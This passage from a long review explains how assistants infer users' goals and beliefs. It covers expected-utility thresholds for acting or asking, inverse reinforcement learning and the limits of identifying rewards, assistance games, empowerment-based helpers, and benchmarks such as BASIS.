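The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. If p is the probability that the user has the goal, the formula for acting is:

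expected utility of acting = p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)

Here u(act, goal) is the value to the user of the program acting when she has the goal, and u(act, no goal) is the value of the same action when she doesn't. The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. Suppose the utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, are:

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
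| --- | --- | --- |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Asking is as good as doing nothing when 0.8p + 0.9(1 − p) equals 0.4p + 1.0(1 − p), which happens at p = 0.2. Acting is as good as asking when 1.0p + 0.3(1 − p) equals 0.8p + 0.9(1 − p), which happens at p = 0.75. The program should therefore do nothing below 0.2, ask between 0.2 and 0.75, and act above 0.75.

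The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, the utilities of an unwanted question and an unwanted action might each be 0.3 lower. The threshold for asking then rises to 0.5, while the one for acting stays at 0.75. If questions are annoying enough, the program should never ask. For example, subtracting 0.2 from both of the original utilities for asking would leave a single threshold of 0.54, above which the program acts and below which it does nothing.

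For the letter prompt, p has to be the probability that the user wants help with a letter, not the probability that she is writing one. If 99% of people who type "Dear" and a name are writing letters but only 5% want help, p is 0.05, and with the utilities above, the Assistant should have stayed hidden.

The rule also needs accurate probabilities, which a good AUC doesn't guarantee. LookOut's designers first trained it on about 500 emails that were relevant to the calendar and 500 that weren't. If only one in ten of a user's real emails is relevant, a program trained this way will overestimate p unless someone corrects for the difference. An uncorrected estimate of 0.75 would correspond to a true probability of 0.25, so a program about to act on that estimate should ask the user instead.

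Horvitz also looked for ways to reduce the harm from wrong guesses. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the user the most relevant week and let her choose the day. It also waited before offering help, and waited longer after long messages, because users wanted time to read them first.

### Whether language models detect unstated goals

People tell a language model what they want in words, but often leave part of it out. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays at once from the customer's current account, which goes overdrawn.

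They tested language models on 500 planning puzzles of five kinds, such as stacking blocks or directing a rover. In each puzzle, a person had several goals, usually about four, but had told a robot only some of them. The models received the robot's goals and the plan the person expected it to follow, which rested on false beliefs about the starting position. The models then had to list all the person's goals.

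Sikes and Sreedharan used two versions of the prompt. In version A, they told the models that the goals in the person's mind might differ from the stated ones. In version B, they told the models that the robot had only some of the person's goals, and that some goals might be impossible to achieve. No model responded with a question under either version. This is weak evidence about ordinary conversations, because both prompts required a final answer and nobody was available to answer questions.

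In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write questions about the person's goals. Another language model, which had the list of true goals, answered as the person. The researchers then repeated the two prompts with the answers added. The next table shows the share of puzzles in which a model listed every goal and nothing else. The averages weight each kind of puzzle equally.

| Model and puzzles | Version A | Version B | Version A with answers | Version B with answers |
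| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, average of all five kinds | 18% | 12% | 24% | 27% |
| Gemma, blocks | 13% | 11% | 42% | 47% |
| Gemma, rovers | 22% | 13% | 21% | 25% |
| Qwen, average of all five kinds | 29% | 23% | 24% | 24% |
| Qwen, blocks | 19% | 18% | 27% | 28% |
| Qwen, rovers | 52% | 43% | 37% | 32% |

Asking questions helped Gemma a great deal with blocks but made Qwen worse with rovers, partly because the models added goals the person didn't have. Under version A, the share of Qwen's responses that included such goals rose from 11% before the questions to 36% afterwards. A helper that acts on an invented goal may do more harm than one that misses a real goal.

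The simulated person was also a poor substitute for a real one. It often listed the goals, so the model only had to copy them, and at other times it gave false information. Real users might answer more sensibly, but they couldn't always list everything they want.

Gemma and Qwen are small models, with 26 and 27 billion parameters, so these scores are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. Some errors may also have been unavoidable for any model. A plan that ends by putting block A on block B also leaves nothing on top of A and leaves the robot's hand empty. The person may want either of these results, or they may be side effects. The plan is the same either way, so a model can't tell which is true without asking.

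### Records of goals that users can correct

Software could also show users its guesses about their goals. In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) propose that workplace AI systems keep a lasting record of each person's goals. Like Lumière, the proposal comes from Microsoft researchers, but the record would cover whole projects instead of a few minutes in a spreadsheet.

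Each entry would list the outcome the person wants, the steps that lead to it, the larger goal it serves, who is responsible, who else is involved, and when and where the work happens. An AI system asked to summarise a report could then look up whether the user is preparing for a meeting or drafting a proposal, which may call for different summaries. The record would distinguish goals the user had stated or approved from those the software had only inferred. The system would check with the user when plausible readings of a request would commit her to very different things.

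Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge difficulties with this proposal. They argue for limits on who can see the list of what employees want, because a manager could use it to monitor them. Keeping the list up to date could become a chore. Even a correct guess may not help much. In a study they cite, people were less likely to act on goals written by an AI than on goals they had set themselves, although the AI's goals were equally relevant and better worded.

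Letting users correct the record would also help show whether the guesses were right. But users in the Lumière studies followed wrong suggestions, so people may approve a plausible goal that they didn't have until they read it. Researchers could check for this by asking some users to write down their goals before seeing the software's guess.

### Why there is no exam for goals

A tutor's estimates can be checked against a test from outside the program, such as a state exam. Molinaro and colleagues point out that true labels for goals are rare. The planning puzzles had them only because the researchers made up the goals themselves.

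LookOut came closest to having such labels in real use. It counted an email as relevant if the user opened her calendar soon after reading it. This works fairly well for a narrow goal that leads quickly to a visible action, although it misses people who meant to schedule a meeting and forgot. It would not work for someone who asks for help with a report because she hopes to be promoted. She may finish the report and get the promotion, but neither event would show that she wrote the report to get promoted.

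Asking people afterwards is also an imperfect check. Molinaro and colleagues cite research in which people who listed their objectives often left out ones they later recognised as important. They also note that software mostly has access to what a person has already done, such as documents and messages, while a goal concerns what she wants to happen next. A model could therefore explain all her past work and still be wrong about what she wants now.

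Sometimes the user may not yet have a goal to infer. Horvitz's rule assigns a probability to a goal, which assumes that the user either has it or doesn't. Someone who starts a report may not have decided whether she wants to inform her colleagues or persuade them, and may find out only by writing it. More data about her would not reveal the answer, but asking her might still help her decide.

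## Inferring goals when people make mistakes

Experts working on Lumière judged how likely a user with a given goal was to take each action. Inverse planning instead calculates these probabilities by assuming that people mostly do what serves their goals. According to *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), Baker and colleagues proposed it in 2009 to explain how people infer one another's mental states. Like BKT, it uses Bayes' rule to infer a hidden state from behaviour. But it also needs a planner model, which is an assumption about how people turn goals and beliefs into actions, including the mistakes they make. We cannot tell from behaviour alone which planner model is right.

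### From an action to a goal

The most common planner model makes better actions more likely without ruling out worse ones:

P(a) is proportional to e^(β × Q(a))

Here Q(a) is the value of action a to the person, including its later consequences, and β measures how reliably she chooses well. She chooses at random if β is 0 and almost always takes the best action if β is very large.

Suppose Ruth can end her lunch in a canteen with cake, fruit or nothing, and she wants either a treat or a healthy meal. With β at 1, the model might look like this:

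| | Cake | Fruit | Nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value if she wants a treat | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability that she takes it | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Value if she wants a healthy meal | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability that she takes it | 9% | 67% | 24% |

If the two goals are equally likely at first and Ruth takes the cake, the probability that she wants a treat rises to 0.67 ÷ (0.67 + 0.09), or 0.88. With β at 0.1 it would rise only to 0.55, and with β at 3 it would exceed 0.99. So the conclusion depends on β, much as BKT's estimates depend on the guess and slip rates.

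Researchers call the general task inverse reinforcement learning, which means finding a reward function that explains what a person does. The reward function scores how good each outcome is for her. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the largest published application they know of. It used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh things like traffic, distance and scenery, and it improved route quality by 16% to 24%. Travel probably suits the method, because people repeat many trips and have time to find the routes they like.

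### What behaviour leaves open when the planner is known

Suppose a helper watches Ruth for years and finds that she takes cake on 67% of days, fruit on 24% and nothing on 9%. Values of 2, 1 and 0 with β at 1 fit these figures, but so do 4, 2 and 0 with β at 0.5, or 1, 0.5 and 0 with β at 2. Doubling every value and halving β leaves β × Q(a) unchanged, so the helper can infer only the product from her behaviour. It can't tell whether Ruth cares a lot about dessert and chooses carelessly, or cares a little and chooses carefully. This would matter if the helper had time to help only one of two people.

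It is also unclear whether Ruth makes mistakes at all. According to Rawat and Rust, economists use the same formula but interpret the randomness differently. In their models, people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random because the observer can't see everything that affects their preferences. On the days Ruth takes fruit, she may feel like fruit. If so, a helper that brought her cake every day would be giving her the wrong dessert a third of the time, not correcting her mistakes.

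Fixing β in advance removes the problem of scale, but not all of the ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what unlimited data would still leave open. They found two kinds of change to the reward that have no effect on behaviour:

- **Potential shaping.** One can add a bonus for arriving in a state and take it away again when the person leaves. Ignoring discounting, a bonus of 5 for entering a park and a penalty of 5 for leaving it cancel out on every walk through the park, so they don't affect which route anyone takes.
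- **Redistribution among outcomes.** If an action has several possible outcomes, only their average reward affects the choice. Suppose the canteen sells a mystery box that contains a brownie half the time and a yoghurt the other half. Rewards of 2 for the brownie and 0 for the yoghurt make the box worth 1 to Ruth, and so do rewards of 0 and 2.

Neither matters if the helper only needs to find the best actions in the same environment. But a helper often changes what a person's actions lead to. If it arranges for every box to contain a brownie, the box is now worth either 2 or 0 to Ruth, and her past choices of the box don't show which. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an action's outcome probabilities have changed, the old behaviour may put no limit on that action's expected reward. This strong result requires that rewards can depend on an action's outcome and not just on the action.

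We can always choose a single reward function by convention, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the conventions that economists and computer scientists use. A convention makes the answer unique but adds no evidence about Ruth, whereas watching her in other environments does. If the canteen also sold brownies and yoghurts separately, her choices would show which she prefers. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) builds on this idea by letting the learner create different environments for the person it observes, which is a form of excitation.

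### When the planner is unknown too

Varied environments don't help if the planner could be anything. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation and only has to split this behaviour into a reward and a planner. They prove that any reward is compatible with the behaviour, given a suitable planner.

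Suppose Ruth now takes cake every day. Three simple accounts of her fit perfectly:

| Account | Cake | Fruit | Nothing | How she chooses | What would help her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | 1 | 0 | 0 | Takes whatever has the highest value | Bringing cake |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | 0 | Takes whatever has the lowest value | Keeping cake away |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the values are | Nothing |

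A friend might offer a more believable account, that Ruth prefers fruit but gives in when she sees cake. The friend could test this by asking her to order a day ahead. If she ordered fruit, the friend would feel vindicated, but the result would also fit the rational account if Ruth values fruit more when she orders ahead and cake more when she is at the counter.

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Ruth's behaviour has 10,000 characters. Every account of her has to reproduce that behaviour, so none can be much shorter. The rational account adds only a line or two, to assign a value of 1 to whatever this program does and take the action with the highest value. The perverse account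 needs two more minus signs. The friend's account is probably longer, because it must also specify how tempting cake is, in which situations, and what Ruth would want without the temptation.

The same two minus signs turn any account into its opposite. An observer who relies on simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from what she most wants to avoid, even if the observer starts from the right account. Armstrong and Mindermann prove these claims for any programming language in which the operations involved are short. They only conjecture that the believable account is longer than the three in the table, and they support this with evidence of how intricate human biases are.

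People often agree about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post that draws on their paper, adds that evidence never changes the relative probability of two accounts that make the same predictions. If a helper starts out treating the perverse account as a thousand times less likely than the rational one, it will still do so after watching a million lunches. That is enough to dismiss the perverse account, which nobody believes. It helps much less in deciding whether someone wants cake or is giving in to temptation, because sensible people disagree about that from the start.

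### How this differs from the trouble with BKT

In BKT, the perverse account is that the students who seem to know a skill are the ones who don't, and the assumption that nobody forgets rules it out. Similarly, assuming that β is positive when inferring goals rules out people who prefer worse actions.

BKT's form is fixed in advance, which makes it identifiable under mild conditions, but its inferences can be wrong when that form is wrong. Inverse planning with a fixed planner model is similar, apart from the ambiguities that Skalse and colleagues describe. With an unrestricted planner, the model allows for every possible way of choosing, so its form can't be wrong, but even unlimited data would not single out a reward. Restricting the planner makes inference possible but introduces the risk that the model's form is wrong.

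The errors can be large. Suppose Ruth wants healthy meals but gives in to cake on six days out of ten and takes fruit on the other four. Under the model with β at 1, each cake multiplies the odds that she wants a treat by 7.4, and each fruit divides them by 2.7. After ten days the odds are about 3,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong goal, and after twenty, about 9 million to 1. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that even a very mild mismatch between the planner model and real behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

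### Learning how people err

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two ways to make the planner model more realistic. Researchers can add known biases by hand or learn the planner from data. Evans and colleagues took the first approach in 2015, inferring people's preferences together with biases such as planning only a short way ahead or overvaluing immediate rewards.

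*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) allows for people looking further ahead in some situations than in others. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's way of acting stays fixed, since someone who is still learning may choose badly at first and better later.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) concerns the human judgements that developers use to train language models. Earlier methods gave a lower β to whole situations in which people tend to be biased. The paper argues for considering each response instead, because lowering β for a whole situation also discounts the people who avoided the bias. It also cites evidence that people with known, systematic biases can reveal more about their rewards than perfectly rational people do. For example, if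 someone's errors depend on the stakes, her choices show how much she cares, whereas always choosing the best option would show only which option that is.

To learn a planner from data, researchers can give people tasks with known goals and record how their actions fall short. They can then use the planner to infer unknown goals. This assumes that people make the same mistakes when pursuing their own goals as when pursuing assigned ones, which is plausible for laying bricks but doubtful for choosing desserts. Researchers can't confirm the assumption from behaviour, because they would need to know people's own goals to check it.

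### When the person and the machine adapt to each other

Inference is even harder when the machine changes while observing the person. *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) describes an experiment by Madduri and colleagues at the University of Washington. Participants followed a target on a screen with a cursor they controlled by tensing their forearm muscles. Electrodes on the skin recorded the muscle activity, and a program called a decoder turned it into cursor movements. The decoder and the participant adapted to each other at the same time. Gillam reports that the team's mathematical framework could predict how changes to the algorithm would affect performance, and that features of the interface could shape what users did.

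The team estimated how each user responded by fitting a linear relation between the task and the muscle activity over successive periods. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) shows that these estimates can't be used to tell whether a user is adapting, because a user who changes and one who doesn't can produce exactly the same estimates.

The opposite confusion is also possible. Suppose a user always tenses a muscle with an effort equal to the square of the cursor's distance from the target. At distances of 1 and 2, her efforts are 1 and 4, and the best-fitting line through zero has a slope of 1.8. If the decoder then improves and the distances shrink to 0.5 and 1 as a result, the slope falls to 0.9. She seems to have halved her response to a given distance, even though only the decoder has changed.

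This resembles the average learning curve that three different BKT models shared. Waggoner's proof concerns the fitted estimates, and a researcher could sometimes tell the users apart from the moment-by-moment recordings. That would not work if the cursor never strayed in some direction, because the recordings would then contain no evidence of how the user responds to errors in that direction. He suggests adding small random changes to the decoder, which is another use of excitation. He does not dispute the predictions about the user and decoder together. Those may be all an engineer needs to build a good interface, but they don't show what the user is trying to do or how she learns.

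### Keeping the uncertainty and acting on it

If behaviour can't settle what a person wants, a helper could avoid committing itself to one answer. In an assistance game, a person and a helper share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The helper works like this:

1. It starts with a probability for each goal the person might have.
2. After each of her actions, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule and a planner model.
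3. It takes the action with the best expected result over all the remaining goals, allowing for what it may learn later.

In the most ambitious experiment of this kind, *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), an assistant had to help people build houses in a version of the game Minecraft without seeing the plan. The plan could be any of more than 10^400 houses, whereas earlier studies had considered fewer than 20 goals. A neural network estimated which block belonged in each place and what the person would do next, and the assistant searched through possible sequences of actions before choosing one.

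The participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in random order. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than when they built alone. The assistant learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the player removed one block, the assistant removed the rest of the row. Its lead over the imitator is less impressive than it looks, because Laidlaw and colleagues had only about nine games of expert help to train the imitator on.

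They also tested several planner models. Those that assumed people pursue the goal nearly optimally predicted real players badly, finishing over 95% of a house in five minutes while people finished 42%. The study's assistant used a model that combined planning with imitation of real players, which finished 44%. To train it, the researchers recorded people building from a plan, so they knew the goal behind every action. An assistance game therefore still needs a planner model. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the same point with a person who is building one of two shapes. When she puts a block at the side, what a robot should conclude depends on what she would have done for each shape.

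Keeping the uncertainty also doesn't help when two accounts make the same predictions. A helper that gives equal probability to Ruth loving cake and hating it will still do so after another year of watching her. Bringing cake would be worth 1 or −1 to her, which averages 0, so the helper would have no reason to act. It would never be useful, though it would do no harm. *The Specification Trap* (2025) also objects that being unsure which reward function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. The Minecraft experiment doesn't test this objection, because the players had a plan in front of them.

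### Asking

Skalse and colleagues show that if people are asked to compare short sequences of events, including single steps, their answers determine the reward of every possible step. This removes both ambiguities that remain after watching someone act. The result assumes unlimited answers, a known β and errors that follow the usual formula exactly. It depends on people making errors, because the frequency of mistakes shows how much better one option is than the other. If people always picked the better sequence, their answers would show only the order of their preferences.

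*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that learns from demonstrations and then asks about whatever they left unclear. Someone showing it how to carry a cup might focus on keeping the cup level and forget to keep it away from a laptop. The robot would then ask the person to demonstrate again while paying attention to the laptop. Because the question directs the person's attention, the method fits a separate β for each feature of the task before and after the question. Otherwise, the robot might infer from the earlier mistake that the person doesn't mind where the cup goes.

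Asking questions has had mixed results in experiments. In Sikes and Sreedharan's planning puzzles, it helped one model on the blocks puzzles but made another worse on the rover puzzles. Questions also interrupt people, so Horvitz's rule weighs asking against acting and against doing nothing.

Answering a question is also behaviour, so interpreting the answer requires a planner model too. If Ruth says in the morning that she wants fruit but takes cake at noon, a helper must decide which one reflects what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which the order of the questions changed what people reported as their values. Believing what people say after some thought is usually sensible, and it is enough to rule out the perverse account, but it is an assumption that observation can't supply.

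### Acting only where the goal makes little difference

Some actions help no matter what the person wants. In the Minecraft game, digging out the foundation requires little knowledge of the house, while adding the final decorations requires a lot. A helper could stick to actions like digging.

This works only if the list of possible goals is limited. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, if the reward could be anything, every strategy's worst-case loss is at least half the largest possible loss. Suppose a helper must hand Ruth one of the three desserts, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. The dessert it picks could be worth −1 while another is worth 1, a loss of 2 compared with the best choice. Choosing at random reduces the worst expected loss only to 1.33.

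Laidlaw and colleagues' study included something close to a test of this cautious strategy. One of their assistants had learned to predict builders' actions without seeing the plan, and it acted only when it was highly confident in its prediction. With simulated builders, it reduced the number of actions they needed from 245 to 240, while the assistant that reasoned about goals reduced it to 179. Avoiding the hard inferences was safe, but it missed most of the benefit an assistant could provide in this game.

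### Widening a person's options

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed that a helper should increase a person's control over her surroundings instead of inferring her goal. They measured control by empowerment, which is roughly how much a person's actions affect what happens next. If Ruth has three desserts to choose from, including cake and fruit, and takes each equally often, her choice carries 1.58 bits of information about what she ends up eating, but it carries none if only cake is left. The helper can therefore work out that it should restock the fruit without knowing what she likes.

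*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the idea to more complex tasks and proves that, under certain assumptions, more empowerment guarantees more reward on average. The proof assumes that people follow the usual formula with β and that their goals are spread evenly over all possible outcomes, so it brings back a planner model and a prior over goals. The experiments used only simulated partners. In one cooking game, the method scored 91 and a helper that inferred rewards scored 39, but the latter was a weak baseline, since a helper that acted at random scored 69.

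*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on people. The researchers trained a coding assistant to write only the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. The training examples ended where a language model could no longer predict the programmer's text with enough confidence. For example, if the combined probability must stay above 0.5 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the suggestion ends after three words.

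Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model, without knowing which was which:

| | Trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programmers who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per programmer | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

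The preference was statistically significant, but people may have liked the trained assistant only because it made fewer and shorter suggestions. Going by these averages, programmers accepted about 17 suggestions from it and about 21 from the other assistant. The difference in how relevant they found the suggestions could be due to chance. Ellis and colleagues report success at solving the problems only for simulated programmers, so the study shows that people found the assistant more pleasant to use but doesn't show that they programmed better with it.

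People don't always want more options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which leaves them fewer choices of holiday. A helper that maximised their options might hinder them. Ruth may likewise want the canteen to stop selling cake, because she knows she will give in to it. Removing it would help her by taking away an option, but a helper can't recognise that without some idea of what she wants.

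## Language models that infer what a user believes

A helper can know exactly what a person wants and still fail her because she is mistaken about the facts. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, give the example of a programmer whose Python program stops with an error saying that it can't find a package. He concludes that the package is missing and asks an AI assistant to reinstall it. In fact he already has the package, but the program is running in a different Python environment. (An environment is a separate set of packages, and one computer can have several.)

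If the assistant does as the programmer asks, it repeats an installation that had already worked, and the error comes back. The solution is to run the program in the environment that has the package. The programmer's goal was clear, but he based his request on a false belief.

Ruan and colleagues describe the assistant's task with Bayes' rule:

P(belief | observation, request, dialogue) is proportional to P(dialogue | observation, request, belief) × P(belief | observation, request)

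The observation here is the error the user saw. Suppose 80% of users who see this error and ask for a reinstallation think the package is missing, and the other 20% think their copy is damaged. The programmer then mentions that he installed the package last week, which 10% of the first group and 60% of the second would say. The probability that he thinks it is missing falls from 80% to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.12), or 40%. The language models in the study read the text and wrote an answer without calculating these probabilities.

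An assistant could fix this error by checking which environment is active, without considering what the user believes. The belief matters more for preventing the error from recurring, because a programmer who still thinks the package was missing may start the program in the wrong environment again.

Ruan and colleagues also had software experts examine 100 real conversations between programmers and coding assistants. In 47 of them, the user's instruction was incomplete, incorrect or both, and following it exactly would not have fully solved the problem. The assistants followed the instruction anyway in 22 of these cases. In 16 they asked for clarification but accepted the user's mistaken view of the problem, and they noticed the gap and acted on it in only 9. The sample included only conversations of more than eight turns, so it probably contains more difficult cases than usual.

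### One action, several explanations

The programmer's belief was fairly easy to infer because his goal was obvious. In general, an action depends on both what a person believes and what she wants, so it can fit several combinations of the two. The instructions that *AutoToM* (2025) gives to a language model include a clear case: someone who wants to hinder others will act against her own belief. Suppose Maya tells a colleague which drawer a key is in:

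| | Maya believes the key is on the left | Maya believes the key is on the right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She wants to help | Says "left" | Says "right" |
| She wants to hinder | Says "right" | Says "left" |

If Maya says "left", she may be a helpful person who believes the key is on the left or an unhelpful one who believes it is on the right. If all four combinations of helpfulness and belief were equally likely at first, the probability that she believes "left" stays at 0.5 after her answer, even if she repeats it ten times.

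We can infer her belief only if we know her goal, and vice versa. If we are 90% sure that she wants to help, we can be 90% sure that she believes the key is on the left. Watching her fetch the key for herself would also reveal her belief, because she would have no reason to mislead herself.

The general calculation covers both unknowns at once:

P(goal, belief | actions) is proportional to P(goal, belief) × P(actions | goal, belief)

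*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) extends this to beliefs that change over time. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) simplifies it by assuming that the person knows the true state of the world, so the observer has to infer only that state and her goal.

Some behaviour reveals both what a person wants and what they believe. In an example from *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023), a hungry student walks around a wall to see which food truck is parked on the other side. We can reasonably infer that he was hoping for his favourite and now knows whether it is there. This inference depends on a planner model in which people walk only where it serves their purposes. When behaviour is less informative, people give several explanations. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*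 (2015) asked people to explain a character's choice of restaurant without telling them what the character liked or knew. They favoured preferences and false beliefs as explanations over the character having given in to temptation.

### Inferring the belief and solving the problem

BASIS is a test with 390 cases in which a user's request rests on a false belief. The cases cover software, education, personal preferences and cultural knowledge. A language model wrote the users' beliefs, observations and requests, so the correct answers are known but the users are not real. Each tested model had to produce the user's belief, a profile of the user (such as relevant experience and habits) and a solution. Another language model scored the answers against a checklist for each case.

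In one version, the tested model received three separate requests, and the request for a solution didn't mention the user's state of mind. In the other, a single request told it to infer the belief and profile and use them in the solution. Some runs also included up to ten turns of the user's earlier attempts. The table shows the average share of checklist items that GPT-5.6-Sol, a model from OpenAI, got right:

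| Request | Belief | Profile | Solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three separate requests, no history | 46% | 24% | 24% |
| One combined request, no history | 55% | 24% | 37% |
| One combined request, five turns | 66% | 37% | 60% |
| One combined request, ten turns | 69% | 42% | 68% |

Models that were better at inferring beliefs were also better at solving problems. With separate requests, the six models ranked in the same order on both tasks. This may only mean that some models are more capable in general.

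A model's belief and solution scores could differ widely or change in opposite directions. Given separate requests about software, GPT-5.6-Sol answered 57% of the items on the user's belief correctly but only 24% of those on the solution. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 received the combined request about personal preferences, its belief score rose from 39% to 46% while its solution score fell from 32% to 27%. The averages can't show whether a model solved the same cases in which it had identified the belief.

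*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) compares how well language models answer questions about false beliefs with how well they act on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of passing a task were about an eighth as high when it had to act, which would lower a 90% pass rate to about 53%. GPT-5 showed no significant difference, so the gap is not inevitable.

### Motivations and moral outlooks

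The confound suggests that some states of mind should be easier to infer than others. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025) measured how large the difference can be. They used a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, instead of people to play characters exploring a dungeon, and trained neural networks to identify each character from its behaviour, including the questions it asked.

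Each character had one of four motivations: wealth, safety, exploration or speed. It also had one of nine "belief systems", the moral alignments from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good" and "chaotic evil". These alignments are values rather than beliefs about facts, so the study provides little evidence about whether a system could detect that a user is mistaken about a package.

The networks identified the motivation almost every time and the alignment 34% of the time. The predictions captured 97% of the information needed to identify the motivation and 16% of that needed for the alignment, so the larger number of possible alignments doesn't explain the difference in accuracy. Starace and Soule's explanation is that a character seeking wealth keeps taking valuable things, whereas a character may help a stranger out of kindness, duty or calculation.

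Part of the difference may come from how faithfully Llama played the characters. In one example, a "chaotic evil" character reported a prison warden's abuse to the authorities, and the scoring system gave this action 0.9 out of 1 for staying in character. Starace and Soule suspect that Llama's safety training discouraged it from playing evil characters fully. No observer could infer a character's assigned alignment from its actions if the character doesn't act on it.

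The networks also did much worse when other language models played the characters:

| Model playing the characters | Motivation identified (chance is 25%) | Alignment identified (chance is 11%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 100% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 64% | 11% |

The near-perfect result for motivations therefore depended on training the networks on the same model's behaviour. A system trained on one group of people might likewise do worse with another.

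### Users who forget

A person can also hold a false belief because she has forgotten something. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulated users who choose sensibly given what they remember, but whose memories fade. Each user moves through a T-shaped maze, looking at an object in a room at the bottom, then walking to the top and turning towards the matching object.

At each step, every memory of the object disappears with probability θ. If θ is 0.4, a single memory survives three steps with probability 0.6³, or 22%, so looking more than once helps. The simulated users learned to go back and check again when θ was 0.7, and to skip the room and guess when θ was 1.

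The program that observed them was given the maze, the user's goal and the form of the memory model. It had to infer only what the user remembered at each moment and the value of θ, from eleven possibilities. Different values of θ can produce similar behaviour, and in one run both 0.4 and 0.6 remained plausible for a while. After 100 steps, the program's average error was only 0.009. The same model had generated the behaviour, so this result shows that the method works when its assumptions are true. With real people, the program might misclassify a change of mind or a lapse of attention as forgetting.

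Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the user of what she had seen, or tell her where to go, which carried a larger penalty than a reminder. It rarely helped users with θ up to 0.3 and gave more reminders to moderately forgetful users. When θ was 0.9 or higher, it relied more on directions, because those users would forget a reminder almost at once.

### Alerts that leave out what people know

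*Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested an assistant of this kind on 114 people. Participants watched 24 changing numbers for four drones and clicked on any number that reached a critical value. Each scene lasted less than half a minute, and beforehand participants received a briefing on either 75% or 30% of the problems to come.

Half the participants had an assistant that announced problems in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time. The others had a planner that used an estimate of what each participant already knew. If the briefing had mentioned drone 3's battery, the planner could say just "battery low" and use the time saved to announce a problem the participant didn't expect.

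People understood the shortened alerts. Their first click after an alert was correct 93% of the time, compared with the 29% expected if they had relied on the words alone. Participants caught 85.8% of problems with the planner and 78.5% with the standard assistant. Almost all of the benefit came in scenes with little briefing, where the figures were 86.0% and 74.5%. After fuller briefings, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

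Das and colleagues set what participants knew through the briefings and gave the planner the same information, so the planner had an accurate estimate of their knowledge without having to infer it. The experiment therefore shows what an assistant might achieve with a good estimate, but not whether it could get one from a person's behaviour.

The planner also did not leave people with a better understanding of the scene. Afterwards, participants marked which of the 24 numbers they thought had become critical. Average errors were about the same in both groups, with a difference of 0.020 in the planner's favour and a 95% interval from 0.089 in its favour to 0.048 against it. One participant said about the problems that "each one was forgotten as the next came up". That may not matter to someone who only has to react in time, but it would matter to an operator who has to brief the next shift.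 The experiment can't show whether people forgot what they had understood or had clicked without gaining a fuller understanding.

### Three checks from knowledge tracing

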